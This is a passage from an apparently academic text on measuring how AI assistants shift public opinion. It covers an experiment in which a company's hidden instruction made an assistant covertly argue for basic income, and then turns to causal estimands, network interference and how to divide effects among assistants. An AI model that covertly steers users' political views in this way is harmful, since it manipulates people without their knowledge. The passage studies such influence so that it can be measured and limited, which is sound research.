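The division is valid only under two assumptions. The first is that no participant would receive the argument in the control arm but not in the covert arm, which is easy to believe here. The second is that the hidden instruction affects opinion only through conversations in which the assistant argued its side. This is less certain, because some participants saw basic income mentioned without a clear argument, and those mentions could also have affected their opinions.

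Part of the remaining gap probably comes from how little the covert assistant said. Its sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the overt assistant. Time also matters, since the survey measured the overt effect immediately and the covert effect up to eight weeks after an argument. The covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations among participants whose conversations had offered an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before the survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous seven days. This suggests that the effect fades, but people who talk about the economy on a given day may differ from those who don't, and the researchers warn against reading these figures as causal.

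Participants who were predicted to give the assistant more openings for persuasion had more persuasive conversations, but their opinions shifted no further. The researchers based these predictions on conversations from before the experiment. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 in the bottom third.

An earlier test on the same platform shows that covert instructions can work when people do discuss the subject. The researchers paid participants to talk about social media with an assistant that either argued that it benefits mental health or gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later, and about nine weeks after the instructions were removed it was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero.

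### A steered assistant against an unsteered one

The control group in the eight-week experiment also used an AI assistant, so the study estimates the effect of adding a company's hidden instruction, rather than the effect of using AI at all. This corresponds to the "neutral version" baseline, with the ordinary assistant as the neutral version. If DeepSeek and Claude lean towards basic income without any instruction, or if asking a machine about the economy changes people's views on it, those effects would occur in every arm and cancel out. If both versions had raised support by 5 points, the study would still have reported a difference of about zero between them.

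Average support for basic income changed by much less than 0.034, because the assistant argued against each person's existing view. It argued against basic income with 903 people and for it with 519, including neutral participants whom the researchers assigned to a side at random. Initial opponents moved 0.057 standard deviations towards basic income, and initial supporters moved 0.022 away from it. Weighting these estimates by the 468 opponents and 855 supporters gives a change in average support of about +0.006. This campaign would therefore barely count against a collective-effect constraint on the mean, even though it moved the two camps slightly closer together.

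A company with an agenda would more likely push everyone the same way. Many of the people its assistant tried to persuade would then already agree, and the experiment did not measure how such people respond. Treating the study's effect as a one-way shift therefore assumes that they would move as far as the people who disagreed.

Velez and colleagues list reasons their experiment could overstate or understate an assistant's effect in other settings. They would expect a smaller effect in a prominent election or on a more polarized issue than basic income, which has had support from politicians in both parties. The payments and added features also created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would. On the other hand, the instruction was deliberately mild, and the researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive or give them slanted sources. Participants had used the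 assistant for only a month and knew they might encounter persuasive information. The researchers also dropped a survey planned for four weeks after the experiment because the effect was already so small, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

A more forceful assistant might also drive people away. Even with the mild instruction, users in the covert arm rated the platform slightly more biased than the control group did (by 0.12 standard deviations) and were slightly less willing to recommend it (by 0.11).

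### The effect of an assignment, a policy or a conversation

The covert and overt figures differ partly because they measure the effects of different things. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) sets out several estimands that researchers can easily confuse when the treatment is a conversation. Three of them matter for judging an assistant.

| Estimand | Definition | Question |
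|---|---|---|
| Assignment effect | $E[Y_i(z) - Y_i(z')]$ | How would opinions differ if people were in condition $z$ of the experiment instead of $z'$? |
| Policy effect | $E[Y_i(\pi) - Y_i(\pi')]$ | How would they differ if one system replaced another? |
| Conversation effect | $E[Y_i(c) - Y_i(c')]$ | How would they differ after one exchange of words instead of another? |

$E$ denotes the average over people. A *policy*, $\pi$, is the rule a system uses to produce its next message from the conversation so far. It includes the hidden instructions, the model's training, and settings such as how random its replies are. A company sets the policy, but the conversation also depends on what the user writes.

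Fresh and Shin illustrate the problem with an experiment on civility. The researcher assigns chatbots at random, and a therapist and an internet troll both get the same rude one. The therapist calms it down, while the troll insults it and the exchange gets nastier. Their personalities determine how rude the conversations become, and may also affect the opinions that the researcher wants to measure. Random assignment therefore identifies the effect of being given the rude chatbot, provided that one person's opinion doesn't depend on another's assignment. Identifying the effect of a rude conversation requires further assumptions.

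A company that studied its own logs could make this mistake. If users who had discussed the carbon tax with its assistant supported the tax more than other users did, they may already have supported it more before those discussions. Estimating the complier effect in the eight-week experiment avoids comparing such self-selected groups but requires the two extra assumptions.

For a rule about one assistant, the policy effect is the most useful of the three, because the policy is what the company can change. The covert arm comes close to measuring it, since the hidden instruction was the only difference between that arm's assistant and the ordinary one. The overt arm also differed in that the survey gave participants a conversation about basic income, and a company has no comparable way to make its users discuss a public policy. A policy effect still depends on what users ask about. The same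 hidden instruction would affect more conversations during a recession, when more people ask about losing their jobs.

### From users to a population

If nobody influences anybody else, people who don't use the assistant are unaffected by it, and the effect on the whole population is

$$\bar{Y}(\text{with}) - \bar{Y}(\text{base}) = r \times \tau .$$

Here $r$ is the *reach*, the share of the population who use the assistant, and $\tau$ (tau) is the average effect per user. Suppose 40% of adults use an assistant whose maker gives it a hidden instruction like the one in the eight-week experiment. With the study's 1-point effect, national support changes by 0.40 × 1 = 0.4 points. Multiplying both ends of the study's interval by 0.40 gives a range from −0.6 to 1.5 points. The assistant would satisfy a rule with a tolerance of 2 points, but we couldn't tell whether it satisfied one with a tolerance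 of 1 point.

The range covers only the chance variation in the study's estimate. It is calculated as if the 40% were exact and the country's users resembled the participants, who were paid to chat and were more Democratic and more politically engaged than registered voters in general. It also leaves out whatever users pass on to their friends and relatives, which could make the total effect larger.

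To estimate the change in public opinion, each effect has to be multiplied by the share of the public it applies to. The 1-point figure is already an average over everyone in the covert arm, including the 40% who never saw basic income mentioned, so multiplying it by the share of users who discuss politics would count the rarity of such discussions twice. The 21-point figure applies only to people who have an openly persuasive conversation. If 40% of the public uses the assistant, the average shift would be 8.4 points only if every user had such a conversation. If one user in a hundred did, it would be 0.40 × 0.01 × 21, or less than 0.1 points.

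A reach of 40% is also high for a single product. Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos surveyed American adults three times in March and April 2026. In the last survey, 4.3% said they had used Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in the past week. With that reach, the same 1-point effect would move national opinion by 0.04 points (−0.07 to 0.16).

### How often politics comes up

In terms of Chen and colleagues' framework, usage data help show whether people receive a message at all. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Velez and colleagues take these figures as further evidence that chatbots have few opportunities to persuade.

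But these are shares of conversations, and the effect on a population depends on shares of people. The covert arm of the eight-week experiment shows how far apart the two can be. Its members had about 65 conversations each, and the assistant mentioned basic income in 3.4% of them. If every conversation had had the same chance of a mention, the share of people who saw at least one would have been

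$$1 - (1 - 0.034)^{65} \approx 89\% .$$

The actual share was 60%, because the openings were concentrated in some people's conversations. Even so, it was far above 3.4%. With 0.51% of conversations about elections, the same formula gives an estimate that about 28% of users would have had at least one such conversation over the eight weeks. The true figure would be lower if a minority of enthusiasts had most of these conversations.

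The shares also change quickly. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of American conversations with Claude on Election Day touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. Most people wanted information, such as where a candidate stood on an issue. They were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding how to vote in contests that get less attention, such as judicial races and ballot measures. An assistant could therefore have little effect on a presidential race but a larger one on a local referendum, where voters know less and ask for more guidance. An estimate averaged over a year and all political questions would not show these differences.

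*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of Anthropic's data published in the newsletter Free Systems, also found that users get information from Claude, not recommendations. This is only partly reassuring, because information can persuade. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight persuasion strategies, telling the model to supply facts and evidence was the most effective. Even when a user asks a factual question, such as what a carbon tax would cost, the choice of facts in the answer can affect their opinion.

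### Asking users whether an AI changed their minds

Researchers could skip the experiment and ask users, "Has the assistant made you more or less supportive of the carbon tax?" Pollsters often ask such questions about news events. In 2017, 29% of registered voters in an Alabama poll said that allegations of sexual misconduct against the Senate candidate Roy Moore made them more likely to support him. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, argue that many of these people meant only that they supported him anyway. Psychologists call this *response substitution*, which means answering a different question from the one asked.

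Graham and Coppock tested the explanation with information that few participants would have known already. One example was an accusation of sexual harassment against Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota. When they asked people how the accusation changed their support, 87% of Democrats said it made them less likely to support him, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. They also ran a randomized experiment in which only some participants read about the accusation. Reading about it lowered Republicans' support by 2.0 points on a seven-point scale and had almost no effect on Democrats, although people's own answers had suggested a larger effect on Democrats.

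They then compared the usual wording with a *counterfactual format*, which asks people for their present opinion and then what it would have been if they had not known the information. They checked both formats against a randomized experiment for ten pieces of information and two parties, which gave 20 comparisons. The usual wording got the direction of the effect wrong in 12 comparisons and the counterfactual format in 3, all of them cases where the true effect may have been zero. Still, the counterfactual estimate differed from the experimental one by more than chance would explain in 6 of the 20 comparisons, and for Cornish it showed only about half of the drop among Republicans.

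The two formats can also produce conflicting results about real events that no one can randomize. *Did Trump's Indictments Rally His Base?* (Barari, Coppock and colleagues, 2024) used both to ask about Donald Trump's indictment over classified documents. When asked directly, Republicans said the indictment had increased their support for him. In the counterfactual format, Republican primary voters' answers implied it had reduced their intention to vote for him by 1.6 points.

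In the carbon tax example, response substitution could make the assistant appear to have changed opinion when it hadn't. Suppose 54% of users support the tax, 46% oppose it, and the assistant has changed nobody's mind. If a third of each group answers the question about the assistant's influence by expressing their own view of the tax, 18% will say that the assistant made them more supportive and about 15% that it made them less so. A pollster could then report a net gain of 3 points and cite the answers as evidence that the assistant polarizes its users.

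The counterfactual format would avoid some of this, but it is harder to use for an assistant than for a news story. People who had just read about the accusation against Cornish only had to imagine not knowing one fact. Someone who has consulted an assistant for five years would have to imagine never having seen thousands of answers, most of them forgotten, or anything they read because of those answers. People also tend to remember their past opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, so many users whose views had changed would probably report no change.

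## When users influence one another

The estimate of a 0.4-point shift in national support, from a 1-point effect on 40% of adults, assumes that users don't affect anyone else's opinion. In practice they do, which is called interference. For example, a user who starts to support the carbon tax may persuade a colleague who has never used the assistant.

### Direct, spillover and total effects

With interference, each person has far more than two potential outcomes. Ben's opinion may also depend on whether Ada, Chen and everyone else use the assistant. Twenty people can be divided into users and non-users in more than a million ways, and Ben could hold a different opinion under each. Researchers therefore study a few averages of these outcomes.

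The *direct effect* is the change in a person's opinion from their own use, with other people's use held fixed. The *spillover effect* is the change from other people's use, with the person's own use held fixed. The total effect, the gap between the actual and baseline worlds, includes both. *Optimal Experimental Design for Network Experiments under Interference* (2026) similarly models each person's outcome as the sum of a starting level, an effect of their own treatment and an effect from the people connected to them.

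These names vary between fields. Epidemiologists have long studied interference, because vaccinating some people can protect others. Jia, Boyer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* that epidemiologists call the difference between the two worlds the "overall effect". In epidemiology, a "total effect" compares a vaccinated person in a vaccinated community with an unvaccinated person in a community that has less vaccination or none. Statisticians who study networks usually use "total effect" to mean the difference between everyone having the treatment and nobody having it. A rule about an assistant, however, concerns the share of people who actually use it.

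### Why the control group stops being a baseline

Random assignment makes two groups alike at the start, but it doesn't stop them from talking to each other. If people in the control group hear the assistant's arguments from users, their opinions are no longer what they would have been without the assistant. The difference between the groups then leaves out any influence they share.

A small trial in a large country has less of this contamination, but it still misses the spillover. The 3,160 people in the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion lived among millions of voters in three states, so probably few of them knew one another. The control group was therefore similar to people in a world without covert persuasion. But the experiment couldn't show what would happen if 40% of each person's acquaintances had the covert assistant.

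### The amplification model

A one-line model shows how large the error can be. Suppose that person $i$'s support for the carbon tax, on a scale from 0 to 100, is

$$y_i = a + b z_i + \gamma \bar{y}.$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 for users and 0 for non-users, $b$ is the direct effect, and $\bar{y}$ is average support in the country. If average support rises by 1 point, each person's support rises by $\gamma$ (gamma) points in response. Everything else that affects opinion is in $a$. *Regression adjustments for estimating the global treatment effect in experiments with interference* (Chin, 2019) analyses a more detailed version in which people respond to the average among their own friends.

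As an invented example, let $b$ = 1 point, $\gamma$ = 0.6, and the share of adults who use the assistant be $p$ = 0.40. A user's support is $a + b + \gamma\bar{y}$ and a non-user's is $a + \gamma\bar{y}$, so they differ by $b$, or 1 point. Multiplying this difference by $p$ gives 0.4 points.

To find the true shift, average the equation over everybody. The average of $z_i$ is $p$, so

$$\bar{y} = a + bp + \gamma\bar{y}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \bar{y} = \frac{a + bp}{1-\gamma}.$$

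If nobody used the assistant, $p$ would be 0 and average support would be $a/(1-\gamma)$. The total effect is the difference:

$$\frac{bp}{1-\gamma} = \frac{1 \times 0.4}{1 - 0.6} = 1 \text{ point}.$$

The extra 0.6 points come from people responding to one another. Use of the assistant first raises the average by 0.4 points. Everyone responds to that rise by moving another $\gamma \times 0.4 = 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ points, then responds to the second rise by moving another 0.144, and so on. The steps, including the first 0.4, add up to 1 point. If $\gamma$ were 1 or more, the steps would never shrink and support would grow without limit, so the model only makes sense when $\gamma$ is below 1.

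With $a$ = 21.2, the baseline is 53 and actual support is 54.

| | Baseline world | Actual world | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 53.0 | 53.6 | +0.6 |
| Users | 53.0 | 54.6 | +1.6 |
| Everyone | 53.0 | 54.0 | +1.0 |

The non-users' opinions have moved 0.6 points. Jia and colleagues calculate the total effect by multiplying the direct effect by reach, then adding the spillover onto non-users, which here gives 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 point. A rule with a tolerance of half a point would pass this assistant on the 0.4 points alone but fail it on the total.

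### When interference shrinks the effect

People's opinions sometimes move away from those of the people around them. *Estimating Total Treatment Effect in Randomized Experiments with Unknown Network Structure* (Yu, Airoldi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an advertisement that persuades an elderly person to wear a face mask, after which a teenager decides that masks are for old people. In the model, $\gamma$ is negative in such cases. With $\gamma$ = −0.6, users' opinions rise by 0.85 points and non-users' fall by 0.15, so the total effect is 0.4/1.6 = 0.25 points.

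| $\gamma$ | Gap between users and non-users | Gap multiplied by reach | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | 4 |

The gap is the same in every row, so it provides no information about which row describes the country.

The total effect can have the opposite sign from the gap if people react to others' *use* of the assistant as well as to their opinions. Suppose news spreads that many of the tax's supporters got their arguments from a chatbot, which lowers everyone's support by 0.6 points. If people influence one another in no other way, support ends up 0.4 points higher among users and 0.6 points lower among non-users. Users are still 1 point more supportive than non-users, but the national average has fallen by 0.2 points.

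For this reason, the 0.4-point figure isn't a safe minimum. Researchers who estimated how many deaths COVID-19 vaccines averted often multiplied direct protection by the number of people vaccinated and described the result as a lower bound. Jia and colleagues tested that claim in a simulated epidemic. The bound held when the vaccine's efficacy, the disease's transmissibility and its fatality rate stayed constant, but it could fail when the disease became more transmissible or deadlier.

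### The missing intercept

Macroeconomists have the same difficulty when they use differences between regions to study a whole economy. *Estimating the Missing Intercept* (Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman, 2025) illustrates it with a simplified economy in which an extra dollar of government spending in one region raises that region's output by a dollar relative to the others. The spending also raises inflation, so the central bank raises interest rates. Higher rates reduce consumption in every region, so national output rises by less than a dollar. Comparing Virginia with Wisconsin can't reveal this drop in consumption, because it happens in both states.

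The name comes from the equation for a straight line. If researchers plot support for the tax against use of the assistant, the slope of the line is the gap in support between users and non-users, and the *intercept* is support among non-users. In the amplification model, the intercept is $a + \gamma\bar{y}$, which is 53.6 in the actual world and 53 in the baseline world. Comparing groups in the actual world gives the correct slope but can't show that the assistant raised the intercept by 0.6.

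Comparing regions doesn't help if people respond to national opinion. For example, 60% of adults might use the assistant in one region and 20% in another, with average support differing by 0.4 points. Dividing that by the 40-point difference in use gives 1 point per user, which is only the direct effect.

Matthes and colleagues recover the missing part by combining regional comparisons with changes in the national economy over time. They must assume that a few common factors explain how regions move together, and that the underlying shocks are uncorrelated. Even with these assumptions, their annual data on American states contained relatively little information about the national effect of government spending. With richer quarterly data on counties, they did find large effects of stock market wealth on national employment and wages. The single launch of an AI assistant provides much less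 variation to learn from.

### Randomising whole towns or regions

If people influence one another only within their own region, researchers can randomise regions instead of individuals. For example, they could give the assistant to 40% of adults in one region and to nobody in another, choosing both the region and the users at random. With the same numbers as before, average support would be 54 in the first region and 53 in the second, and the 1-point difference is the correct total effect. Comparing users with non-users inside the first region gives the direct effect, which is also 1 point. Comparing the first region's non-users with the second region gives the spillover, which is 0.6 points. A real trial would need many regions of each kind, because two regions could differ for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

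This is a *two-stage randomised trial*, a design that *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes for measuring the indirect effects of vaccination. *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* reports a trial in Honduras that used it. The researchers randomly assigned each village a share of households to treat, and then randomly chose the households. They expected households to influence their neighbours, partly because an earlier study in another part of Honduras had found signs that social contact increased the take-up of a nutrition programme. They could separate the effects without mapping who talked to whom, but they had to assume that influence stayed within each village.

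When influence crosses the boundaries, the estimate shrinks towards the direct effect multiplied by reach. If a share $s$ of the influence on each person comes from their own region and the rest comes from the country as a whole, the difference between the two kinds of region is

$$\frac{bp}{1-\gamma s}.$$

With $s$ = 0.9, a trial would measure an effect of 0.87 points. In online networks, far more influence crosses between groups. Chin cites a LinkedIn experiment in which the best available grouping of members kept only 35.59% of connections inside a group. If influence on opinions about the carbon tax crossed between groups to the same extent, the trial would measure 0.51 points, about half of the total effect.

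Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu (2024), in *Exploiting Neighborhood Interference with Low Order Interactions under Unit Randomized Design*, mention other difficulties. Precision depends on the number of groups, and there may be too few even when the groups are clearly separate. It may also be impossible to get consent from everyone in a group.

### Exposure mappings and limited interactions

Researchers can also record who is connected to whom and adjust for those connections. An *exposure mapping* reduces other people's use of the assistant to a short summary for each person, such as the share of their friends who use it. Researchers then compare people whose summaries differ, which requires assuming that the summary contains everything about other people's use that affects a person's opinion. A simple share would be the wrong summary, for example, if close friends matter more than distant ones.

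It is also the wrong summary if people respond to their friends' *opinions*, as in the amplification model. Those opinions depend on those of friends' friends, and so on through the network, so no short summary is exactly right. Chin includes several steps of the network and ignores the rest, because the influence weakens with distance. In the carbon-tax example, counting use by people themselves, their friends and their friends' friends gives 0.4 + 0.24 + 0.144 = 0.78 points of the true 1 point. Counting everyone up to five steps away gives 0.95 points.

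Gao, Harshaw and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Impossibility of Specification Testing of Interference Models* that researchers can't check the choice of summary from the experiment alone. When researchers are unsure which of several networks is the right one, they can use a method based on ordinary regression from *Linear models for causal inference under network interference* (Tong and Balkus, 2026), but they still need candidate networks to start from.

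The easiest way to learn what happens when everybody uses the assistant would be to look at users whose friends all use it too, but such people are rare, even in a complete network. If 40% of people use it at random, somebody with ten friends has about a 1 in 9,500 chance that all ten are users. Cortez and colleagues address this by assuming a limit on how friends' influences combine. In the simplest case, each friend who uses the assistant adds a fixed amount to a person's support, whatever the others do. The next case also allows pairs of friends to have a joint effect, for example when a second friend's agreement makes the first friend's argument more convincing. With such a limit, people with both users and non-users among their friends also provide useful information, so the estimate is much more precise. But it will be wrong if larger groups matter, as when someone changes their mind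 only once most of their friends have. The method also requires a known network.

Yu and colleagues don't need to know the network if each treated person's influence adds to the rest, but they do need to know average opinion before the experiment. They subtract it from average opinion afterwards and divide by the share of people treated. In the example, this gives (54 − 53)/0.40 = 2.5 points, the effect if everybody used the assistant. The effect at actual use is 0.40 times that, or 1 point, which is just the difference between average opinion before and after. As Yu and colleagues acknowledge, this works only if opinion would otherwise have stayed the same.

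### Causal message passing

*Causal message passing* also works without an observed network, but it uses many measurements over time instead of two. Shirani and Bayati (2023), in *Causal Message Passing for Experiments with Unknown and General Network Interference*, model each person's outcome as a weighted combination of "messages" from everyone else, which depend on those people's earlier outcomes and treatments. The weights are unknown, but in a large population the average outcome follows a simple rule from one period to the next, and researchers can estimate that rule from the averages alone.

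In *On Evolution-Based Models for Experimentation Under Interference*, Shirani and Bayati (2025) explain the idea with a campaign that tells randomly chosen people about the benefits of exercise. Two friends who already talk every day may now talk about exercise. Nobody records the conversation, but both friends' workout times can change over the following days. Because the campaign chooses people at random, it activates a representative sample of the hidden connections between people.

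A small version for the carbon tax shows how this works. Suppose that people respond to average support in the previous week:

$$\bar{y}_t = a + b p_t + \gamma \bar{y}_{t-1}.$$

A company gives the assistant to a random 20% of adults for two weeks and to 40% in the third. Average support starts at 53 and rises to 53.200, 53.320 and 53.592 over the three weeks.

- Use was the same in weeks 1 and 2, so the rise of 0.12 must be people's response to the 0.20 rise in the week before. Hence $\gamma$ = 0.12/0.20 = 0.6.
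- The rise in week 3 was 0.272. The continuing response accounts for 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.072 of it, and the remaining 0.2 comes from an extra 20% of adults using the assistant. Hence $b$ = 1.

The researchers can now use the equation to calculate how average support changes over time. With 40% use, it settles at 54, and with no use it stays at 53, so the total effect is one point. They found this without data on who is friends with whom.

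The method requires repeated measurements and changes in the share of people treated. *Higher-Order Causal Message Passing for Experimentation with Complex Interference* (Bayati, Luo and colleagues, 2024) requires an initial period with nobody treated, followed by at least two treatment levels. The basic version also assumes a dense network, where no small group has most of the influence. Shirani and Bayati (2025) extend the method to networks where a few people do have most of the influence, provided that researchers know who they are.

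Most importantly, the rule that links one week to the next has to be the same with and without the treatment. Shirani and Bayati warn that strong trends over time can invalidate the results. For example, if a hot summer had added only 0.04 points in week 2, the rise would have been 0.16 and the estimate of $\gamma$ would have been 0.8 instead of 0.6. Since $b$ is known to be 1 from comparing users with non-users, the estimated total effect would double to 2 points. Shirani and Bayati also warn about treatments that change who influences whom, which an assistant could easily do if people started asking it about politics instead of asking their friends.

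### The test on real experiments

Researchers have mostly tested message passing in simulations, where they know the true effect. Tan, Shirani and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Message Passing Against Network-Aware Methods on Real Experiments*, applied it to two field experiments with about 7,000 and 4,000 participants. For confidentiality, they describe the setting only as a service in which providers share customers, as drivers for a ride-sharing company do. For three outcomes in each experiment, they compared a basic method that ignores interference, a method that uses the recorded network of providers and customers, and message passing, which doesn't use the network.

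Message passing and the network method gave the same direction for all six effects. The basic method gave the opposite direction for four of them, including the effect on the outcome that would decide whether the company adopted the change. For that outcome, message passing and the network method also gave matching results on statistical significance in both experiments.

Six matches out of six is weaker evidence than it seems. Only one of the network method's six estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero, so the direction of the other five was uncertain. Message passing found four significant effects, including three where the network method found none, and Tan and colleagues can't tell whether those three were real effects that the network method missed or false positives. A rule with a tolerance of 2 points depends on the size of the effect, but they published only directions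 and significance, so nobody outside the project can tell whether the methods agreed on size.

### People and AI accounts on one platform

On a social network, some of the accounts that influence people may be AI agents posing as people. A collective-effect constraint concerns what people think, but a platform that can't tell people from AI agents will measure an average over both. Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026) extend message passing to this case in *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*.

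Their method starts with a probability that each account is human, which could come from bot-detection software. They sort accounts into groups with different average probabilities and different amounts of treatment. In a large group, the average probability is close to the actual share of humans, so the method doesn't need to classify each account correctly. They compare how the groups' outcomes change over time to estimate how humans and AI accounts each respond. They then project what the outcomes for humans would be if everybody were treated and if nobody were.

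They tested the method on a simulated dating forum with 200 accounts, half playing humans and half playing bots. The treatment replaced one of the four discussions in a user's feed with a success story about a couple who had met on the site. The outcome was how many of the four items the user liked or replied to. On average over ten runs, the treatment raised this number by 0.505 for humans and lowered it by 0.418 for bots, so the average over all accounts rose by only 0.043. The standard methods detected almost no effect. When the new method used a fairly accurate bot detector, its estimates for humans were off by an average of 0.037.

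Claude Sonnet 4.5 played every account in this test, including the "humans". Its instructions made the humans optimistic and the bots cynical about happy posts, so their opposite reactions were part of the design. The test shows that the method can separate two groups that respond differently, but not that real people and real bots differ in this way. The fitted equation also adds the same spillover for both kinds of account, so its results could be misleading if people follow the crowd and bots don't.

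### An assistant whose users talk offline

The company behind a private assistant knows who uses it, but not whom those users talk to at work or at home. Without that information, researchers can't use most exposure mappings, or the limited-interaction models that require a network. A survey could ask people how many of their friends use the assistant, but many wouldn't know, and their answers would reveal little about friends of friends.

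Message passing can work when conversations between users aren't recorded, but it needs frequent and very precise measurements of the outcome. Ride-sharing companies record every trip automatically, but nobody records opinions that way. Even a random poll of a million people on a yes/no question has a margin of error of about 0.1 points, and the estimate of $\gamma$ in the carbon-tax example depended on a weekly change of only 0.12. The method would be more practical for outcomes recorded in the assistant's own logs, such as how often users ask about the tax, though these don't measure public opinion.

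Randomising towns is the best fit, because it uses geography instead of a recorded network. A company could give a random set of towns a version of its assistant without a particular instruction or feature, and pollsters could survey users and non-users in every town. The baseline would be the "neutral version", since the company can no longer create towns where the assistant never launched. The trial would have to be large. If the change in support naturally varied between towns with a standard deviation of 3 points, it would take about 70 towns of each kind to measure the effect to within about 1 point either way, even if pollsters surveyed every resident.

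Such a trial would capture the influence of conversations among neighbours and colleagues in the same town, but not influence that reaches every town at once. If the assistant's users changed what national politicians said about the tax, and those politicians changed minds everywhere, that part of the effect would still be in the missing intercept.

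## Other assistants, the media and shared responsibility

The carbon-tax example has so far included only one assistant. Real countries have several, along with newspapers, broadcasters and campaigns that may push opinion the same way at the same time. Their combined effect isn't always the sum of their separate effects. When it isn't, people can disagree about how much one assistant contributed even if they know exactly how much support the tax would have had in every alternative world.

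### Two assistants that lean the same way

Suppose two assistants, A and B, both favour the tax. The table shows support in each possible world for two invented cases.

| Assistants available | Support if the effects overlap | Support if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 50% |
| Only A | 54% | 50% |
| Only B | 54% | 50% |
| Both | 54% | 54% |

When the effects overlap, removing either A or B alone changes nothing, because the other is enough to keep support at 54%. But removing both lowers support by 4 points, and whichever assistant came first raised it by 4. This is *overdetermination*, in which several causes are each enough for the same result. It could happen if 40% of adults used one assistant or the other, their average support rose by 10 points as a result, and anyone who lost A asked B instead.

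The opposite case could arise if people distrusted a single chatbot but believed a claim once two agreed on it. Neither assistant would change opinion on its own, and removing either would undo the whole 4-point rise. Each would have a *removal effect* of 4 points, and the two effects would add up to 8 points, twice the actual change.

If a rule limited each assistant's removal effect to 2 points, both assistants would pass when their effects overlap and fail when both are needed to move opinion, even though together they moved it by 4 points in each case.

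### Four ways to divide a joint effect

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide what a group of players achieves together. Applied to assistants, it imagines them arriving one at a time, records how much support changes when each arrives, and averages the result over every possible order. With overlapping effects, A adds 4 points if it arrives first and nothing if it arrives second, so its *Shapley value* is

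$$\tfrac{1}{2}(54-50) + \tfrac{1}{2}(54-54) = 2 .$$

If both assistants are needed to produce the change, A adds nothing when it arrives first and 4 points when it arrives second, so its average contribution is again 2 points. The next table compares this averaging rule with three others, assuming that people use A and B equally.

| Rule | Each assistant's effect if they overlap | If both are needed | Question it answers |
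|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0 | 4 | What would change if this assistant went and the other stayed? |
| First addition | 4 | 0 | What would this assistant have done with no rival? |
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | How can we split the joint effect without favouring any order of arrival? |
| Share of use | 2 | 2 | How much of the joint effect matches this assistant's share of the market? |

The removal effect is the right number for predicting what a ban on A would do, but it is a poor measure of responsibility. When the assistants' effects overlap, each company can truthfully say that its assistant made no difference.

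First addition removes that excuse, but it measures each assistant's effect in a world without rivals, which may never have existed. It also attributes no effect to either company when their assistants change opinion only in combination. A regulator could instead attribute the change to the assistants in the order they launched, which would avoid counting the same 4 points twice. But B's maker, arriving second, could then lean as far as A already did without being held responsible.

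Shapley values always add up to the joint effect, so they are attractive for dividing a fine. But no ban would change support by 2 points in either case. Banning A alone would change it by 0 or by 4, and A's Shapley value is the same either way. The values also depend on what counts as a separate assistant. With a tolerance of 1.5 points, two overlapping assistants with 2 points each both fail. If a third launches with the same lean, each gets 4/3, or about 1.3 points, and all three pass although support is still 54%. A company could get the same result by selling its assistant under two names. The calculation also requires the level of support for every combination of assistants. Ten assistants have 1,024 combinations, and pollsters can measure support only under the existing one.

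A rule based on share of use needs only usage figures and an estimate of the joint effect. Fortune (2026) reported that Google's Gemini had more than 750 million monthly users and ChatGPT an estimated 810 million. If they were the only assistants, ChatGPT would account for 52% of any joint effect. These totals double-count people who use both assistants, and they give someone who asks one question a month the same weight as someone who asks hundreds. Hardt and colleagues make a similar objection to market share as a measure of power online, where opening an account is easy and usually free. The more serious problem is that usage figures contain no information about the answers, so if A leaned towards the tax and B were neutral, B would still get half the blame.

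### How far one firm could move people

Performative power, Hardt and colleagues' measure of how far a firm could move people from where they are now, doesn't require anyone to divide a joint effect. For opinions expressed as numbers, and leaving chance aside, it is

$$P = \sup_{a}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl|\,Y_i(a) - Y_i\,\bigr| ,$$

where $N$ is the number of people, $Y_i$ is person $i$'s present opinion, and $Y_i(a)$ is the opinion they would hold if the firm took action $a$. The symbol "sup" picks out the largest average that any available action can reach or approach.

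Because $P$ is the largest of these averages, the average effect of any single action is a lower bound on it. Suppose a company could give its assistant three different instructions, which would move people by 0.2, 1.4 and 3 points on average. Testing only the second would show that the company's power was at least 1.4 points. Hardt and colleagues apply this reasoning to an earlier study of search advertising, which found that an advertisement in the top position got 0.0048 more clicks per view than one in the second position. This difference is 21% of the average click rate in the second position, and it is a lower bound on the search engine's power over what people click. Extending the result from one viewer to the whole population requires assuming that the advertisements one person sees don't affect what others click.

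The eight-week experiment with a covert assistant can be read in the same way. Its estimate of 0.034 standard deviations is a minimum for how much a company could influence similar users, because an untested instruction, such as a more forceful one, might have a larger effect. For the same reason, such tests could show that a company exceeded a limit on performative power, but never that it complied.

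Performative power also differs from what a collective-effect constraint limits. It measures how far an assistant could move opinion from its present level, so an assistant that had already moved support by 5 points and could move it no further would have zero power. Conversely, A can have a removal effect of zero and still have a great deal of power, because its maker could instruct it to argue *against* the tax.

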